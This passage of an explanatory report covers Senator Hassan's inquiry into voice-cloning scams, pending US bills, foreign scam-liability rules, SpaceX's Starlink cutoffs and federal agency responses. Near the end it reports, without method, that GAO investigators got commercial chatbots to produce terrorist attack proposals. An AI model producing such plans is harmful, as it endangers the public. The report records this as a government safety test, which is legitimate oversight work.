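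Some senators who took part in the committee's debate had reservations. Mike Lee, a Republican, said the bill must not undermine free speech, and Alex Padilla, a Democrat, thought the duties on platforms, game developers and others might need more work. The committee narrowed liability for replicas that resemble a non-famous person only by coincidence. This matters for stock voices because a library of thousands is bound to include some that resemble a real person's voice.

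The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026, the latest formal step reported. The full Senate and the House would have to pass it by January 3.

| | AI Fraud Accountability Act | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | People who use AI impersonation to defraud | People and services that make or spread unauthorized replicas |
| Who could enforce it | Prosecutors and the FTC | The person copied, or a holder of their rights |
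| Consent checks required? | No | No |
| Liability for a voice company | Only if it takes part in the fraud | If its service is "primarily designed" for unauthorized replicas |
| Latest reported step | Referred to committee, March 2026 | Approved by committee, June 2026 |

Neither bill would require companies to authenticate users and obtain consent before anyone can clone a real person's voice. Winters asked senators for this requirement, but the bills he named would instead deal with scam advertisements, scam reporting and suspicious payments.

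### Labels for AI audio

California and the European Union do put duties on toolmakers, but these concern labels, not consent.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are available in the state. They must put a hidden disclosure in the audio, images and video those systems generate, and offer the public a free tool to detect it. Lawmakers postponed the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. A company can be fined $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. ElevenLabs introduced its watermark in June, shortly before the new start date, though the timing does not prove the law was the reason.

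The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic audio so that software can recognize it. The duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market. It applies to US and British companies that offer their tools in the EU.

Like ElevenLabs' watermark, these labels may help investigators after a scam call, but they do not warn the person who answers it.

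The federal government may try to override state rules like California's. In a December 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace them. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. In June 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office said talks were under way on a package that could combine AI protections, possibly including the NO FAKES Act, with limits on some state laws.

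Technology companies complain that differing state rules are hard to comply with. Winters replied in his testimony that Congress could solve this by setting a national minimum that states may exceed. He argued that blocking state laws before federal protections exist would leave older Americans exposed. His argument is particularly strong for voice cloning, because neither of the two main federal bills would replace California's labelling duty with one of its own.

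### Liability in other countries

The EU, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore can hold some technology, phone or financial companies liable if they do too little to protect consumers from scams, but the United States has not gone that far, according to ABC News. The four jurisdictions' rules differ widely.

| Place | Who may have to pay | When | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Banks and payment firms | A customer is tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 | Domestic transfers only |
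| EU, under a deal reached in November 2025 | Payment firms and online platforms | A criminal poses as the customer's bank, or a platform leaves up fraudulent content after a warning | Starts after a transition period |
| Australia | Banks, phone companies and some online platforms | A company fails to take reasonable steps against scams | Applies only to industries the government designates |
| Singapore | Banks and phone companies | A company neglects set duties and a customer loses money to phishing | Excludes payments the customer authorized |

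The UK system gives victims the most certain refund. The sending and receiving firms normally split the cost, even if neither did anything wrong, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. House Republicans fear that such guarantees make customers careless. The UK rules partly address this by letting firms refuse refunds to grossly negligent customers, unless those customers were vulnerable.

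Most of these rules would not have helped Del Mastro. She sent her money abroad, which rules out a UK refund, and authorized the payments herself, which rules out Singapore's scheme. The EU deal guarantees refunds when a criminal poses as the customer's bank, but her caller posed as a kidnapper. Under Australia's law, she might have had a claim if a bank or phone company had failed to take reasonable steps.

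None of the four systems was designed for companies that make AI voices. Australia's could most easily be extended to them, because its government can designate more industries without a new law. If it designated theirs, a voice company would have to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, which is close to what Hassan asked the four companies to describe voluntarily.

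## What have the letters led to?

By early December 2026, neither Hassan nor any of the four companies appeared to have published a reply to her letters. The only public response is the general statement that ElevenLabs gave Axios when the letters came out. The latest publications listed on the website of the Joint Economic Committee's Democrats do not cover any replies from the companies.

The companies may have answered privately. Congressional offices often hold replies back until they issue a report, and some never release them. LOVO had less than six weeks to answer before it filed for bankruptcy.

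Nothing on record shows that the letters changed the companies' practices. ElevenLabs began watermarking its audio in June, ten weeks after Hassan asked about watermarks, but California and the European Union were both about to require such labels. In late July, testers reported that they could still clone a voice on Speechify by ticking a box.

### What a ranking member can compel

Hassan could not force the companies to reply. As ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, she could send and publish letters, question witnesses and direct the minority's staff. A subpoena, which legally obliges someone to testify or hand over documents, normally needs the chair's approval or a majority vote. The committee has 12 Republican and eight Democratic members, so Hassan would have needed the chairman's support or at least three Republican votes.

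The committee's own powers are less clear. In 2025, Agence France-Presse reported that the committee could make Elon Musk testify about his company SpaceX, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Even if the report is right, Hassan could not have used that power alone.

Companies often answer such letters anyway, because a refusal can become a news story and an answer gives them a chance to influence any law that follows. A senator in the minority may also be running a committee a year later, as Hassan is about to do.

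Companies also have reasons to say little. Hassan asked how many people had cloned voices without consent, and someone could cite a large number in a lawsuit or a complaint to regulators as evidence of what the company knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to describe its policies and leave out the figures.

### The wider inquiry

Hassan sent the voice-cloning letters nine months into a broader investigation into scams. She launched it on July 10, 2025, with a public survey and a paper on the economic harm from scams, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Announces Major Effort to Combat Scams* (2025). She has since questioned satellite internet providers, dating platforms, AI developers, federal agencies, data brokers and phone companies.

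On December 11, 2025, Hassan and Senator Josh Hawley sent seven AI developers letters that were more demanding than those to the voice companies, with a deadline of January 14, 2026. The letter to Anthropic, which the Joint Economic Committee has published, contains 16 requests. The senators asked how much the company spends on preventing scams, how many people work on this, and whether it blocks access from places known for scam activity. They also asked what identity information the company collects from users and how it checks that information, a question missing from the April letters.

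The deadline had no legal force, and the seven companies' answers do not appear to be public. Anthropic's published totals of banned accounts do not include the separate fraud figure the senators wanted.

| Inquiry | Reported change afterward | Evidence that the inquiry caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite internet | SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals near scam compounds | Weak: many others were pressing SpaceX |
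| Dating platforms | None found | None |
| AI developers | None found that answers the senators' requests | None |
| Data brokers | Many made it easier to opt out, according to Hassan | Moderate: the timing fits, but the account is hers |
| Federal agencies | The FBI and FTC promised simpler reporting | Strong for the promise, which they made to Hassan in person |
| Voice cloning | ElevenLabs added a watermark | Weak: new laws required labels |

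Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, are the best example of companies changing their practices. When Hassan announced a report on data broker breaches, she said it was encouraging that "many companies took steps to improve opt-out options" after her investigation began, according to the Joint Economic Committee. She has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because making an opt-out page easier to find costs little and anyone can check whether a company has done it. Adding a live consent check would cost a voice-cloning company more and might lose it customers.

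### SpaceX and the scam compounds

SpaceX's case shows how hard it is to tell whether a letter caused a company's decision. In July 2025, Hassan wrote to the company about scam compounds in Southeast Asia that used its satellite internet service, Starlink. Experts she cited said criminals liked Starlink because it was portable and did not depend on national phone networks. According to the trade news site Broadband Breakfast, she asked what SpaceX knew, what it was doing to prevent criminal use and how much revenue it had made from the scams.

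In October 2025, SpaceX executive Lauren Dreyer wrote on X that the company had "proactively identified and disabled over 2,500 Starlink Kits" near suspected scam centers in Myanmar. The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* reported that politicians and others had called on the company to act. Hassan was one of those politicians, so her letter may have contributed to the shutdown.

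The timing does not establish more than that. AFP pointed out in *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers*, published by Arab News, that Dreyer did not say when SpaceX had disconnected the terminals. Earlier that month, AFP had published an investigation of Starlink dishes on the compounds' roofs. In the same week as Dreyer's post, Myanmar's military announced that it had raided KK Park, a notorious compound, and seized 30 terminals. PBS describes growing US pressure in the same period through sanctions, prosecutions and a new federal Scam Center Strike Force. The reported parts of Dreyer's post mention cooperation with law enforcement but do not credit Congress.

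SpaceX began much wider cutoffs in Myanmar on July 2, 2026, according to Burma News International's *Users Along Thailand-Myanmar Border Fear Isolation as SpaceX Restricts Starlink Internet Access*. This was almost a year after Hassan's letter but only two days after the Associated Press and the documentary program FRONTLINE published an investigation of scammers' use of American technology (ABC News, *How global scammers use US tech to fleece people*, 2026). Two days is a short time to plan such a step, but reporters often contact companies well before they publish, so the cause is unclear here too.

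At least some scammers stayed online. In August, local sources said that gangs south of the border town of Myawaddy had replaced Starlink with fiber-optic cables, according to Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. If a voice-cloning company blocks scammers, they could likewise switch to another tool.

The cutoffs also hurt people uninvolved in the scams. In Burma News International's *255 CSOs Urge SpaceX to Spare Civilian Starlink Access in Myanmar*, civil society groups asked SpaceX to target the gangs instead of shutting down the whole service, because many civilians live under internet blackouts imposed by the military government. By November, Starlink had become scarce in war zones. Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026), a report on a bombing that killed 11 people in the Sagaing region, linked the shortage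 to the danger civilians face from airstrikes.

### What the federal agencies answered

Hassan had more success with the government, where she had Republican support. In December 2025, she and the Joint Economic Committee's three other leaders, two of them Republicans, wrote to the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, the Treasury and State and to the FTC. They asked which technology companies, including AI companies, the agencies worked with to fight overseas scam compounds. In the letter to the Treasury, which the committee published as an example, they also asked for the department's budget, its staff numbers and the amount of money it had returned to victims. The deadline for replies was January 21, 2026.

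The committee followed up with a hearing on March 25, which Hassan led with Schweikert, the chairman, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *ICYMI*. She described a man from Derry, New Hampshire, whose mother had lost $80,000 to callers posing as the FBI. He had gathered evidence for the real FBI and the bank but was still struggling to get help. An FBI official, Gregory Heeb, promised to contact him. Heeb and Lois Greisman of the FTC also agreed to work with Hassan to make scams easier to report, according to a press release from Hassan's office, *Senator Hassan Secures Commitments from FBI & Department of Justice*.

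Hassan also said that New Hampshire police officers her office had contacted did not know the Scam Center Strike Force existed. Its director, Karen Seifert, acknowledged that it had no established way of working with state and local police, and agreed to discuss the problem further.

### The October 2026 study

On October 27, 2026, Hassan and Representative Don Beyer, the committee's senior House Democrat, released a study of how federal agencies fight scams from international criminal compounds. They found that the government was not doing enough and that its partnerships with private companies were fragmented and voluntary, the Associated Press reported. No agency could tell them how much money the government as a whole had seized from overseas compounds or returned to victims.

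| Agency | Money returned to victims | Period | Limit of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | $336 million | 2025 | Money returned to scam victims |
| Federal Trade Commission | $1.83 billion | Fiscal year 2025 | Could not separate losses to overseas compounds |
| Secret Service | More than $770 million | Fiscal years 2024 and 2025 | Covers a range of fraud schemes |

Even the full total is small compared with the losses:

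$336 million + $1,830 million + $770 million = about $2.9 billion

The Secret Service figure is roughly a sixth of the nearly $18 billion in cyberfraud losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025. The real share is probably lower, because the figure covers two years and many victims never report their losses. The State Department added only that foreign police forces it supports had seized sums "in the low hundreds of millions of dollars", and referred the committee to other departments for details.

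The study also raised concerns about cuts at the State Department, which had ended a program that trained police in Bangladesh to investigate cyberfraud. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime had recently described Bangladesh as an emerging center for scam operations. The department told the committee that it had the tools it needed.

Several Justice Department officials told the committee that private companies should focus more on preventing scams. The Associated Press notes that lawmakers and regulators have not given companies clear incentives to do so. Hassan and Beyer recommended closer cooperation among agencies, more support for victims and more private-sector involvement. They also urged Congress to pass pending legislation for a single federal strategy and a central place to report scams.

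The study does not seem to draw on the voice-cloning letters. The committee's summary describes it as a study of federal agencies, and neither that summary nor the Associated Press story mentions the letters or any replies. A few days later, Hassan told Marketplace that the private sector had a "spotty record" on scams. She described banks' responses as fairly sophisticated and said social media platforms were not doing enough, but she did not discuss voice-cloning companies.

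### The ReportScams.gov Act

After sending the April letters, Hassan introduced legislation with Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican. It would change how the government handles scams but would place no duties on AI companies. Eight federal agencies now take complaints about scams, and a victim may not know which one to contact.

According to a press release from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, *Senators Hassan, Scott Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Establish ReportScams.Gov*, the bill would create a website, ReportScams.gov, where anyone could report a scam and find help. The site would send each report, with the victim's contact details, to the relevant federal agencies and state police. Supporters quoted in the release say the bill would also set up a steering committee of the agencies involved, require regular public reports and give the government four years to meet a target for reducing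 scams.

The main benefit for fighting voice-cloning fraud could be better data. If the form asked victims whether they recognized the caller's voice and whether they kept a recording, officials could begin to separate suspected clones from other AI-related fraud. Hassan's office does not say whether the form would include such questions, and victims often still could not tell a clone from a human impersonator.

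The bill was still pending in late October, and neither chamber appears to have passed it since. If it lapses with the other pending bills on January 3, 2027, Hassan and Scott could reintroduce it.

### What changes in January 2027

The Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Senator Vows AI Hearings After Watchdog Gets Platforms to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2026) that Hassan is due to become chair of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in the new year. She will then be able to set the committee's agenda, call hearings and direct a larger investigative staff.

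She will also be able to use subpoenas. Under the committee's rules in recent years, the chair could issue one if the ranking member did not object, and could otherwise ask the committee to vote. The Democratic majority should be able to win such a vote if it stays united. Two of Hassan's Republican partners, Hawley and Scott, may also be on the committee. *Senate Report 119-8* (2025), from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, lists both as members, though the membership could change in January.

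A subpoena would work better against some of the four companies than others. ElevenLabs and Speechify have US addresses, but VEED is in London, and the Senate could find it hard to enforce a subpoena against it unless it has staff or records in the United States. LOVO's bankruptcy trustee may now control that company's records. A subpoena also can't produce figures that a company never collected.

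Hassan would have to decide to pursue voice-cloning fraud through her new committee, and she does not appear to have announced any plan to do so. Her change of jobs does not turn the April letters into subpoenas. The AI hearings she is preparing are instead about how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that threaten national security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined that danger at her request, and its investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce proposals for a terrorist attack in the United States.

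The GAO's method would also work for voice cloning. Its investigators tested the products themselves rather than relying on the companies' descriptions of their safeguards. Hassan could ask them to try cloning a voice without consent with ElevenLabs, Speechify and VEED, which would answer part of her third request even if the companies never do.
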